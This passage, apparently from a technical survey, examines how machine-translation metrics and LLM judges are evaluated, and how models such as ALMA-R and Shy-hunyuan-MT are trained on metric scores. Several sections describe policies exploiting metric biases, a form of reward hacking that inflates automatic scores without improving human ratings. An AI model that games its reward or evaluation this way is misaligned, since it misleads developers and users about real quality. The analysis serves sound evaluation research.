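Ties may have lowered the LLM judges' accuracy on single translations. The control gives every translation of a text the same score, so it is right only when the raters' scores are tied, which happens in about 19% of pairs. An LLM judge that often gives two translations the same round number will lose accuracy for the same reason. A judge built on OpenAI's o3 avoided most of this loss and reached 0.549 with references, against 0.499 for a version without them. The version with references also did better on the two language pairs that had none, so the references can't be its only advantage.

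Learned metrics also missed some of the worst failures. A few systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, or replied in a mixture of languages when asked for Bhojpuri. WMT used F1 to measure how well each metric identified translations that raters had scored below 10 out of 100. F1 combines the share of these bad translations that a metric finds with the share of translations it flags that are in fact bad.

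| Rater or metric | Serbian | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 86% | 78% |
| Claude 4 | 73% | 61% |
| MetricX-25 | 49% | 37% |
| COMET-22 | 42% | 30% |
| chrF | 17% | 36% |

Lavie and colleagues also calculated how far apart two systems' scores must be before a developer can trust the difference. A gap of 0.87 BLEU points is usually statistically significant, so the systems would probably rank in the same order on other texts of the same kind. A developer needs a gap of 3 points to be 80% confident that human ratings would also show a significant difference. For COMET-22, the two thresholds are 0.004 and 0.017. The gain of 1.1 BLEU points in the TED talk experiment falls between the two BLEU thresholds, though the thresholds come from other languages and much newer systems.

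### The 2026 results

WMT then changed how it measures agreement on single translations. The 2025 measure counted every pair of translations equally, whether raters had scored them 90 and 50 or 82 and 80. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) proposed instead taking the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores for every two translations of the same text, and computing Pearson's correlation between these differences over all pairs. Getting the 40-point gap wrong now lowers a metric's result much more than getting the 2-point gap wrong. On WMT's 2024 data, the new measure also ranked uninformed control metrics more sensibly.

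The human scores came from contrastive ESA. *Hy-MT3* reproduces some of the results from WMT's 2026 findings, which cover eight priority language pairs.

| Metric | Systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
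| COMETKiwi | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The best LLM judges were now well ahead of chrF and COMET-22 at rating single translations, even without references. Tencent's team writes that all LLM judges clearly outperformed conventional metrics, but in its own table the judge that ran on Llama 3.3, an older open model, was behind chrF on both measures.

COMET-22 recovered to a narrow lead over chrF on single translations, while BERTScore, one of the best metrics at this level in 2025, fell far behind both. The change of measure and the new languages, which included Vietnamese, Indonesian and Northern Sámi, may each account for some of this. WMT (2026) also used different references, which were machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected, rather than translations people had written from scratch. An overlap metric therefore partly measured how closely one machine translation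 resembled another.

### Cohere's case against xCOMET and MetricX

A month before the 2026 conference, the AI company Cohere announced that it had stopped using learned metrics as its main measure of quality. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) write that xCOMET and MetricX "no longer correlate well with human evaluation" and that strong general models are better judges. They attribute this finding to WMT's 2025 report.

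That report can't support the claim about xCOMET, because WMT used xCOMET that year only as a baseline for marking errors, not for scoring translations. The 2026 results do support it. The largest xCOMET model did worse than chrF on both systems and single translations, and much worse than the best LLM judges. In 2024, a combination of three xCOMET models had been among the best metrics in WMT's MQM test, with 0.866 for systems. The two results are not directly comparable, partly because the 2024 result comes from a combination of models. WMT also still used individual sentences in 2024, and the MQM data covered only three language pairs, so longer texts and new languages, and not only better translations, may have contributed to xCOMET's weaker result in 2026.

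The evidence on MetricX is mixed. In 2025 it ranked systems much less reliably than GPT-4.1, but it was more accurate on single translations (0.530 against 0.489). Excluding the systems tuned on metrics removed some of its weakness at ranking systems. The 2026 results in *Hy-MT3* do not include MetricX.

Kocmi and colleagues also ran their own test, using Cohere's raters' judgements of 24,000 translations into ten languages. A GPT-5.4 judge ranked 51.0% of pairs in the same order as the raters, compared with 44.9% for the 3.5-billion-parameter xCOMET and 43.7% for a version of BLEU. The result again supports the claim about xCOMET, but the test did not include MetricX.

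Kocmi and colleagues argue that translations have become too good for the older metrics to compare reliably. Human raters found major errors in 15.8% of one strong system's translated segments on the 2024 test texts and 24.0% on the 2026 texts. When errors are rare, the researchers argue, differences in xCOMET scores mostly reflect the metric's bias towards certain wording.

The choice of metric can greatly change how a system compares with others. Google Translate scored slightly higher than Cohere's new model on the 2024 texts when measured by xCOMET (80.8 against 80.6), but 15 points lower on the 2026 texts when scored by a GPT-5.6 Sol judge. The 2026 texts were harder, which may explain part of the difference. Cohere also had a stake in the result, because it had trained its model partly on an LLM judge's scores and then used an LLM judge to compare it with competitors. The warning from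 Lavie and colleagues about metrics used in training also applies to LLM judges.

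## ALMA-R: preference tuning on pairs ranked by metrics

Developers can create preference pairs for translation by ranking translations with a metric instead of paying raters. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues did this in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) with ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model built on Llama 2. They reported that the resulting model, ALMA-R, matched or outperformed GPT-4 and the winners of WMT's competitions. Most of their evidence came from the same metrics they had used to rank the training pairs.

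### From direct to contrastive preference optimisation

The training method is a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts from the reward with a KL penalty described earlier. The policy that maximises this reward gives each output the probability

π(y|x) = π_start(y|x) × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all outputs for source x add up to 1. Solving for r gives β × log(π/π_start) + β × log Z. Two translations of the same source share the same Z, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss shown earlier, with β × log(π/π_start) in place of each r.

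DPO requires running two models on every pair, the policy and the starting model. The loss can also fall while the policy becomes less likely to write the better translation, as in this invented example with β at 0.1:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the better translation | −20 | −25 |
| Log probability of the worse translation | −18 | −40 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.17 |
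| Contrastive loss | 20.80 | 25.20 |

The better translation is now about 150 times less probable, but the DPO loss has improved because the worse translation's probability has fallen by an even larger factor. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that both probabilities also fell when another translation model, Tower, was trained with DPO. Tower's chrF score for translations out of English dropped from 52.3 to 49.9.

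Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) uses the loss in the last row of the table:

loss = −log σ(β × log π(better) − β × log π(worse)) − log π(better)

Contrastive preference optimisation drops the starting model, which halves the memory and computation, and adds the ordinary imitation loss on the better translation. In the example, the imitation loss rises from 20 to 25, which outweighs the gain from the wider gap. Xu and colleagues justify dropping the starting model by replacing it with an imagined ideal model that always writes the better translation. Under that assumption, their loss without the imitation term is an upper bound on the DPO loss, apart from a constant.

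### How Xu and colleagues built the pairs

The source texts came from FLORES-200, a collection with 2,009 sentences per language. Xu and colleagues used English paired with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, in both directions, and did the following for each sentence:

1. Take three translations: the reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA itself.
2. Score all three with the largest versions of COMETKiwi and xCOMET, without using the reference for comparison, and average the two scores.
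3. Keep the translation with the highest score as the better one and the translation with the lowest score as the worse one. Discard the third.

This produced about 20,000 pairs without anyone comparing the translations. The worse translation in a pair could still be good, which helped. When the researchers replaced it with a copy of the better one with words deleted or swapped, most of the gain in translating out of English disappeared. Gooding and Mansoor's reward models for summaries also learned fine distinctions badly from pairs in which one summary was obviously worse.

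The researchers also added human preferences between Google Translate and GPT-4 translations from English into German and Chinese. People had compared 2,112 pairs and judged 485 of them to be ties. Adding these data hardly changed the scores. The researchers attributed this to the many ties and possible bias among the raters. But they measured the effect only with metrics, so the human preferences may have improved the translations in ways the metrics didn't measure.

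### References that lost

The metrics often scored the machine translations above the references. The table shows how often this happened.

| Direction and model | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Into English, ALMA | 73% | 60% |
| Into English, GPT-4 | 79% | 54% |
| Out of English, ALMA | 42% | 35% |
| Out of English, GPT-4 | 49% | 38% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that references can be worse than machine translations, so imitating references limits a model. Their example is the English reference "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." The Chinese source gives the full name of the CEP, Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council, and states that Martelly had been selected for it five times. GPT-4's translation includes both details.

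But FLORES sentences were written in English, and professional translators put them into the other languages. The English "reference" is therefore the original, and the Chinese "source" is a translation of it. Michel Martelly was the president of Haiti, so the original probably means this was the fifth council of his presidency, and the Chinese translator misunderstood it. GPT-4's version does match the Chinese better, as the metrics indicated. Still, the results for translation into English do not show that machines outperformed human translators, because no human had translated those sentences into English.

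Only the results for translation out of English compare machines with human translators, and in those results the references had the higher average score on both metrics. This comparison may still be unfair to the translators, because in Freitag and colleagues' study professionals ranked human translations first but metrics did not. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) describes another set of preference pairs in which many of the rejected translations were human.

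### Results according to the metrics

Xu and colleagues trained ALMA on the pairs once, changing only 12 million added parameters. These are average scores for translations out of English on WMT's 2021 and 2022 test sets:

| System | COMETKiwi (largest) | xCOMET (largest) | COMET-22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 83.5 | 92.9 | – | – |
| WMT winners | 84.8 | 93.8 | 88.4 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4 | 83.8 | 93.2 | 87.7 | 33.2 |
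| ALMA | 82.7 | 92.8 | 87.0 | 31.9 |
| ALMA, imitation of the better translations | 82.4 | 92.5 | 87.1 | 30.9 |
| ALMA, DPO | 82.1 | 92.3 | 86.8 | 30.9 |
| ALMA, DPO with imitation | 84.7 | 93.5 | – | – |
| ALMA-R (CPO) | 85.7 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 27.0 |

When translating from English, ALMA-R came first on the two metrics used to rank its training pairs. On COMET-22, which compares translations with references, it was level with GPT-4 and behind the WMT winners. Its BLEU score was almost five points lower than before preference tuning. When translating into English, ALMA-R came close to GPT-4 on both ranking metrics, and its BLEU score barely changed.

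Most of CPO's advantage over DPO came from the imitation term. Adding that term to DPO raised COMETKiwi by 2.7 points, and dropping the starting model raised it by another point.

### Better translations or only better scores

Suppose a metric overrates translations that spell out every abbreviation. It will mark such translations as better in the training pairs, and the policy will learn to spell out more abbreviations. If the same metric also scores the policy's translations, they will gain points even if readers see no improvement. A second metric with the same bias will seem to confirm the gain.

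Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. To demonstrate it, they had a model write 20 translations of each sentence and used COMET to select one. Among sentences whose chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. COMET also scored the selected translations too high compared with human scores. Selecting with BLEURT, another metric trained on human ratings, distorted COMET's scores too, but less. Pombal and colleagues did not test preference tuning, and they expect a weaker effect when a metric influences only the training.

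Xu and colleagues made four checks of their own:

- They rebuilt the pairs with only one of the two metrics. With pairs ranked by xCOMET alone, COMETKiwi rose by 2.8 points out of English, compared with 3.2 when COMETKiwi did the ranking. Little of the gain was therefore specific to one metric, but the two metrics come from the same developer and learned from similar ratings.
- They scored the translations with BLEURT, which rose by 0.8 points into English and 1.0 out of English. BLEURT is less closely related to the ranking metrics, but Pombal and colleagues' results suggest that it is not fully independent of them.
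- They pointed out that DPO and plain imitation had failed to raise the metrics out of English on the same pairs, so a higher score was not easy to get. This is weak evidence, because a method can fail for reasons unrelated to the metric's biases.
- They asked four bilingual speakers to rate 400 Chinese sentences translated into English by ALMA and ALMA-R, on a scale from 0 to 6.

The human ratings are the strongest evidence, and they show that the training improved translations from Chinese into English. ALMA-R averaged 5.16 and ALMA 4.86. ALMA-R's translation was better in 37.5% of cases and worse in 22.2%, so it won about 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. But the raters did not compare ALMA-R with GPT-4 or the WMT winners, and they saw no translations out of English, where COMETKiwi had risen and BLEU had fallen the most.

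### Why the overlap scores fell

A lower BLEU score could mean only that ALMA-R uses different words from the references. Xu and colleagues take this view and argue that BLEU is outdated for strong models. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, looked for the cause by repeating the training with different pairs, ranked by xCOMET alone. The table gives their results for translation out of English.

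| Training pairs | xCOMET | COMETKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA) | 91.9 | 81.2 | 49.5 |
| Reference, GPT-4 and ALMA, as for ALMA-R | 92.8 | 83.6 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4 and ALMA only | 92.4 | 82.0 | 50.7 |
| Reference always the better translation | 87.0 | 80.0 | 39.8 |
| ALMA's own translations only | 92.9 | 83.5 | 49.1 |

Without human references in the preference pairs, chrF rose instead of falling, but two-thirds of the gain in COMETKiwi disappeared. So much of that gain depended on pairs that included a human translation, often as the rejected one.

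Always marking the reference as better moved the model much further from the references' wording and lowered every score. CPO can widen the gap within a pair by making the worse text very improbable. When the two texts come from different writers, the model may therefore learn to avoid one writer's habits instead of errors. This would explain why ALMA's own translations worked so well. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 of these for each sentence, and with carefully chosen pairs they matched the original gains on the learned metrics with almost no loss of chrF. They had no human ratings, so nobody knows which of these models people would prefer.

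Agrawal and colleagues found that the better translations in ALMA-R's training pairs, 45% of which came from GPT-4, were longer on average than the worse ones. Training Tower on these pairs made its translations significantly longer and lowered its chrF score for translation out of English by 2.4 points, although its scores on learned metrics improved. OpenAI's summarisers had also learned to write longer texts. Longer translations may be more complete, but a translator, unlike a summariser, isn't free to add content.

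### What professional linguists preferred

Agrawal and colleagues also compared metrics with human judgements before using them to rank pairs. For each language pair, one professional linguist scored five systems' translations of 200 sentences on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.0 | 79.1 |
| Google Translate | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Tower, 13B | 86.5 | 69.1 |
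| ALMA-R, 13B | 85.0 | 66.0 |
| Tower, 7B | 83.3 | 68.7 |

The differences for German were not significant. For Chinese, GPT-4 and Google Translate were clearly better than the other three, and ALMA-R came last, 13 points behind GPT-4. ALMA-R did much better on the metrics. Over three languages, its xCOMET score into English was less than a point behind GPT-4's, and its MetricX score out of English was the best of all the systems. A single linguist may have unusual preferences, and the Chinese sources were often poorly written, but the human ratings contradict the claim that ALMA-R had caught up with GPT-4.

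The best metric for the task, a combination of two xCOMET models, picked a translation with the linguist's highest score in 47% of cases for German and 49% for English. Several translations could share the top score, so picking at random would have been right about a quarter of the time for German and well over a third for English. For Chinese to English, always picking Google Translate would have been right more than half the time, which no metric achieved.

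Agrawal and colleagues then used the xCOMET combination to build MT-Pref, a set of 18,000 pairs in 18 translation directions. They used the linguists' scores only to choose the metric. Each pair consists of the translations that the metric scored highest and lowest among those from up to six systems. About 46% of the worse translations came from one older system, NLLB, so many of the pairs were probably easier to rank than the translations the linguists scored.

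Training the smaller Tower model on MT-Pref with CPO improved chrF as well as the learned metrics. Agrawal and colleagues also checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the linguists' favourite translation than to their least favourite. It did so 53% of the time before CPO and 60% afterwards, though training it only to imitate the better translations brought it to 59%. No one rated the trained model's translations, and the researchers acknowledge that only human evaluation could confirm the improvement.

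### Direct Quality Optimization

Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, did have professionals check the result. They started with a much smaller model, with 500 million parameters, which translates from English into 30 languages. Their method repeats the following steps five times:

1. Take 8,000 English sentences and assign each to one of five target languages: Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian or Spanish.
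2. Have the current model write 65 translations of each sentence, and score them with COMETKiwi.
3. Pair the highest-scoring translation with a random one that scored at least slightly lower.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

The model produces all the translations itself, so it can't learn another system's habits from the pairs. Each round uses new pairs, which reflect how the model has changed. Scores on three learned metrics rose for all 30 languages, and BLEU rose for all but Hindi.

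Professional translators then used MQM to mark errors in 100 segments each for Japanese and Lithuanian, two languages that the preference pairs did not include. The average penalty fell from 6.3 to 5.2 points for Japanese and from 6.4 to 5.0 for Lithuanian, and both improvements were statistically significant. The translators found fewer major errors in both languages.

The improvement in languages without any pairs suggests that the training drew on what the model had already learned. Latvian, for example, adapts the spelling of foreign names. The original model adapted them inconsistently and the trained model almost always did, although it could not have learned Latvian spelling from pairs in the other five languages. Uhlig and colleagues think that the original model had learned from both good and bad translations, and that the training shifted it towards the good ones. A weak model that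 makes many errors has more room to improve in this way than a strong one.

### How far metrics can replace raters

The most direct test is to show people the training pairs. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this for English to Spanish in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*. Both translations in a pair came from the same model, and COMET ranked them by comparing them with a reference. Annotators who did not know the ranking scored 200 pairs. They scored COMET's choice higher in 112 pairs, the rejected translation higher in 66, and the two equally in 22. Excluding ties, they agreed with COMET in 63% of pairs, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The average scores were close, at 75.0 for the chosen translations and 72.8 for the rejected.

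COMET was not necessarily wrong in the other 37%, since people also disagree about texts of similar quality. For example, OpenAI's raters agreed with each other on only 60% of pairs of summaries by its larger feedback model. Li and colleagues do not report how often a second annotator would have made the same choice, so the 63% could be close to the best possible result or well below it.

Random errors in a metric mainly slow training, but the policy learns the metric's systematic errors. *M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies one such error in COMETKiwi and xCOMET, which reliably recognise very good and very bad translations but often give high scores to fluent ones that leave out or invent part of the content. *M2PO* corrects for this by multiplying the COMETKiwi score by a number between 0.1 and 1, depending on how fully a language model judges the translation to match the source.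 A fluent translation that scores 90 but has a small omission drops to 63, below a clumsy but complete one that scores 80. Training on the corrected scores improved coverage of the source, though Wang and colleagues also used a language model to measure that coverage.

Li and colleagues' final evaluation shows why a metric that is good enough to rank pairs may still be unreliable for evaluating the trained model. COMET rose by 0.65 points for Spanish, whether or not the model saw the preceding sentences. Human scores for 200 test sentences rose by 0.9 points out of 100 with the preceding sentences, but by only 0.06 without them. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) takes more precautions in a related setting by using COMETKiwi only to select translations, scoring them with five other metrics, and adding human ESA ratings for English to Japanese.

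Human evaluations of ALMA-R and Direct Quality Optimization found that training on metric-ranked pairs can improve a model. Whether human rankings would work better is still unknown, because none of these studies trained the same model on the same translations ranked once by people and once by a metric, and then asked raters to compare the results.

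## A translation system trained on metrics and ranked by people

The human evaluations of ALMA-R and Direct Quality Optimization covered only a few systems and a few hundred sentences. WMT's 2025 competition was a much larger test. Tencent's Hunyuan team trained its entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, by reinforcement learning on automatic scores. In August, the system came first in an automatic ranking for 30 of 31 language pairs. People then judged 16 of those pairs, and the system shared first place in two.

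Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) appeared in September, before the human results were available, and cites first place in 30 of 31 language pairs as evidence of state-of-the-art performance.

### A reward made of three scores

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, started from a general model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on large collections of translated text, and then to imitate WMT translations from 2015 to 2024 and the output of larger models such as DeepSeek-V3. Translations with higher automatic scores counted for more in this imitation stage. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

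r = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × xCOMET + 0.4 × J

where J is the score that DeepSeek-V3 gives as an LLM judge. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several translations of the same source.
2. A program computes the reward for each.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the translation's advantage.
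4. Training makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

In this invented example, all three scores run from 0 to 1.

| Translation | BLEU | xCOMET | Judge | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.74 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.34 |

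Because of the division in step 3, the advantages depend only on relative differences within the group. They would be the same if the four rewards were 0.757, 0.759, 0.761 and 0.763. When a model already translates well, its translations of a sentence may differ in reward mainly because of a metric's quirks, and training reinforces those quirks as strongly as it would a real improvement.

GRPO restrains the policy by capping the credit for changing a translation's probability in a single update and by including a KL penalty like the one OpenAI used for summaries.

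Zheng and colleagues then had the model write five translations of each text. A second model, trained with the same reward, either picked one or wrote a new version based on all five. Automatic scores therefore influenced the imitation examples, the policy and the final output. The researchers announce human assessment and ablation studies, which would show what each stage contributed, but they report only automatic scores in the paper's results section.

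### From five metrics to one rank

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' report on the competition. Teams submitted 36 of the 60 systems, and the organisers added the rest, which were general language models and online translation services. Having people rate all 60 would have cost too much, so the organisers used an automatic ranking to choose which ones people would rate.

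For most language pairs, the ranking combined xCOMET, MetricX, COMETKiwi and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. The calculation had four steps:

1. Average each metric's scores over the test set, for every system.
2. Subtract the median system's score, and divide by the distance between the best system and the system a quarter of the way up from the bottom.
3. Average the results over the five metrics, with equal weights.
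4. Stretch the averages onto a scale where the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems.

Step 2 puts the metrics on a common scale without letting one very bad system shrink the differences between the others. If the median is 80, the best score 90 and the lower-quartile score 70, a system with 85 gets (85 − 80)/(90 − 70), or 0.25. The final numbers show how far apart the systems are, not just their order, so for English to Chinese, Shy-hunyuan-MT had 1.0 and the next system about 4.

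Three of the five metrics closely resembled the reward. xCOMET was a smaller version of the model used in training. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the two LLM judges used GEMBA, the same standard prompt that DeepSeek-V3 had used to score translations in training. The organisers had hoped that LLM judges would reduce the advantage of systems tuned on learned metrics, but noted that some teams had used GEMBA as a reward.

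Nobody has established that the usual metrics work for Bhojpuri and Maasai, so the organisers used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first for Maasai but scored 11.5 for Bhojpuri. Zheng and colleagues write that it scored 1.0 in all 31 directions, but their table contradicts this.

### The human ranking

Raters used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two. The places in the table count the human translation as one of the entries. A range such as 2–4 means the ratings could not separate the system from its neighbours. MQM scores are penalties, so −2.5 is better than −6.1. Agreement is the average correlation between raters on texts that all of them scored.

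| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT: place | Its score | Best machine score | Human translation: place | Rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 | none | 0.51 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 1–3 | – |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 9–11 | 0.36 |
| English–Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 3–4 | – |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 2–3 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 4–6 | 0.35 |
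| English–Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 11–13 | 0.23 |
| English–Serbian | 2–4 | 92.2 | 94.2 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | 3–7 | −6.1 | −4.4 | 1 | – |
| English–Ukrainian | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 5–8 | 0.64 |
| Czech–German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 | 9–12 | – |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 1 | 0.69 |
| English–Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 | 1 | 0.53 |
| English–Maasai | 6 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 2 | 0.17 |
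| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 1 | 0.28 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 | 2–3 | 0.85 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and reached the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs. It had usually been well behind Shy-hunyuan-MT in the automatic ranking.

The gap between the two rankings varies widely. In 8 of the 14 pairs rated with ESA, Shy-hunyuan-MT was within 4 points of the best machine translation. It also won the category for open models with at most 20 billion parameters in 10 pairs, beating several systems twice its size. Choosing a small model by the automatic ranking would have worked well for most of these languages, but very badly for Egyptian Arabic.

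### Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian

Egyptian Arabic is a spoken dialect that differs considerably from Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Standard Arabic when the task was to translate into Egyptian. The raters gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 77.0 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2. They probably scored Shy-hunyuan-MT so low because they considered its whole text to be in the wrong language, even though most Egyptians can read Standard Arabic.

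The reward may not have caused this low score. An online translation service and Cohere's small Aya Expanse model scored even lower, at 1.7 and 2.0. Shy-hunyuan-MT's training data also included United Nations documents, which use Standard Arabic. Egyptian Arabic was new to WMT in 2025, so the model could not have learned the dialect from earlier WMT data.

The metrics did not detect the problem, however. The raters gave scores below 4 to all four of the systems with the best automatic ranks for Egyptian Arabic. Most learned metrics take no input specifying the target language. The GEMBA prompt does name it, but the two judges still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 76.3 and 75.0. Scores like these give a policy little training signal for learning the dialect.

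### How much the training signal explains

The organisers list "Automatic scores are biased" among their findings, but they explain the gap more cautiously. They write that it "may be due" to training on xCOMET and an LLM judge, and that other systems that used metrics in training or selection show similar drops. Testing this properly would require human ratings of the same model before and after reinforcement learning, which nobody has published.

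The English to Chinese scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* are consistent with the organisers' explanation. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 0.576 on xCOMET and Algharb, another small system, scored 0.515, but raters gave them 88.2 and 88.4. Shy-hunyuan-MT's large lead on xCOMET, which was part of the reward, brought no visible benefit in the human ratings. It also led on MetricX, which was not part of the reward, so even a lead on a second learned metric did not mean that raters would score it higher. Raters did agree with the metrics that Shy-hunyuan-MT was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring it more than 4 points higher.

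The LLM judges erred in the same direction in four languages where people preferred the human translation to every machine translation. The table combines figures from Zheng and colleagues and from Kocmi and colleagues. The judges' scores are averages of the scores from GPT-4.1 and Command A.

| Target language | Judges: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Judges: human translation | Raters: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Raters: human translation |
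|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 75.7 | 73.0 | 3.2 | 78.5 |
| Icelandic | 77.8 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Estonian | 83.3 | 76.7 | 70.3 | 83.1 |
| Japanese | 85.9 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 89.2 |

Training on a metric may have widened this difference but did not necessarily create it, since Freitag and colleagues had already found that metrics seldom give human translations the highest scores.

Command A offers a better comparison, because people rated both its ordinary version and one prepared for the competition. The competition version was tuned on preferences and used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate translation most similar to the others, usually according to a metric. Lower automatic ranks are better.

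| Language pair | Automatic rank: ordinary | Automatic rank: competition | Raters: ordinary | Raters: competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

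The automatic rank improved in all six language pairs. Raters also saw an improvement in four of them, although the one for Italian was too small to be certain. They rated the German slightly lower, and their score for the Arabic fell by more than half. The competition version also differed in its training data and its use of reasoning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of training on metrics. They do show that a system can improve in most languages and get much worse in a dialect while its automatic rank rises in all of them.

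A system that uses metrics can still rank well with people. Algharb also combined preference tuning with metric-based selection, and human evaluators ranked it first for Chinese and joint first for Ukrainian.

### How far to trust the raters

The human ranking is also limited because the automatic ranking had already removed about half of the systems in each language pair, so raters never saw any that the metrics had badly underrated.

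Agreement between raters ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, but high agreement may not reflect careful rating. Many Arabic translations scored close to 0 and others around 75. If raters apply the same rule about dialect, their scores on such texts will correlate almost perfectly, even if they disagree about everything else. For Chinese, where 39 people rated systems that were mostly within 10 points of each other, agreement was only 0.23. Averaging hundreds of ratings removes much of this noise, but small differences in rank for Chinese and Japanese deserve little weight.

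The Maasai results are hardly usable. The human translation scored 9.6 out of 100 and the best machine translation 9.8, and the four raters barely agreed. For Ukrainian, two raters spent an average of 0.3 seconds per word of the English source text, which is about the time it takes to read it and leaves little time to compare it with the translation.

Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. Kocmi and colleagues mention the difficulty of the texts and the raters' taste as possible reasons. The translations also came from different agencies, so their quality may have varied. Apart from Maasai and Bhojpuri, Shy-hunyuan-MT did worst in languages where raters placed the human translation alone at the top. Raters in those languages may have noticed faults that others missed. Shy-hunyuan-MT may also be weaker in Icelandic and Estonian than in Russian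 or Czech.

Only the Serbian translations were annotated a second time. Serbian readers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, but raters marked every word as an error in some translations that used Latin script instead of the required Cyrillic, and scored them anywhere from 10 to 90. A researcher experienced in translation then re-annotated 40 documents, in nine versions each, and also marked "rewards", passages that were idiomatic and natural without losing the meaning.

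Two systems whose output was almost entirely in Latin script, CUNI-SFT and UvA-MT, had probably been scored too low. Shy-hunyuan-MT had used Cyrillic, and the second annotation confirmed its high ranking. Training on metrics had not made its Serbian stilted. About 3.5% of its words were in rewarded passages, about the same as for Gemini and slightly less than for the human translation (4.2%). Of the 15 error-free translations, seven came from Gemini, five from Shy-hunyuan-MT and three from the human translators.

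### Russian in place of Kazakh

A model can exploit a metric only where bad text scores highly, and text copied from the source does not seem to score highly. Kocmi and colleagues found that the average COMETKiwi score was 0.55 for human translations and 0.23 for untranslated source texts. Replacing the first quarter of a translation with source text lowered the score to 0.46, about as much as leaving that quarter out.

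Fluent text in a neighbouring language is much more dangerous. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues discovered this while preparing reference translations for WMT's 2026 competition (*In the Blind*, 2026). They had seven models translate 3,277 documents, with up to five prompts each, and used MetricX and COMETKiwi to choose the best translation of each document. A language identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, but nine of these were false alarms in which it had mistaken Indonesian for Malay.

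Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. For Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Kazakh isn't related to Russian, but the models and metrics were trained on far more Russian text.

This happened although nobody had trained a model on the metrics. Reinforcement learning on the same scores would train a policy to write Russian whenever it should write Kazakh.

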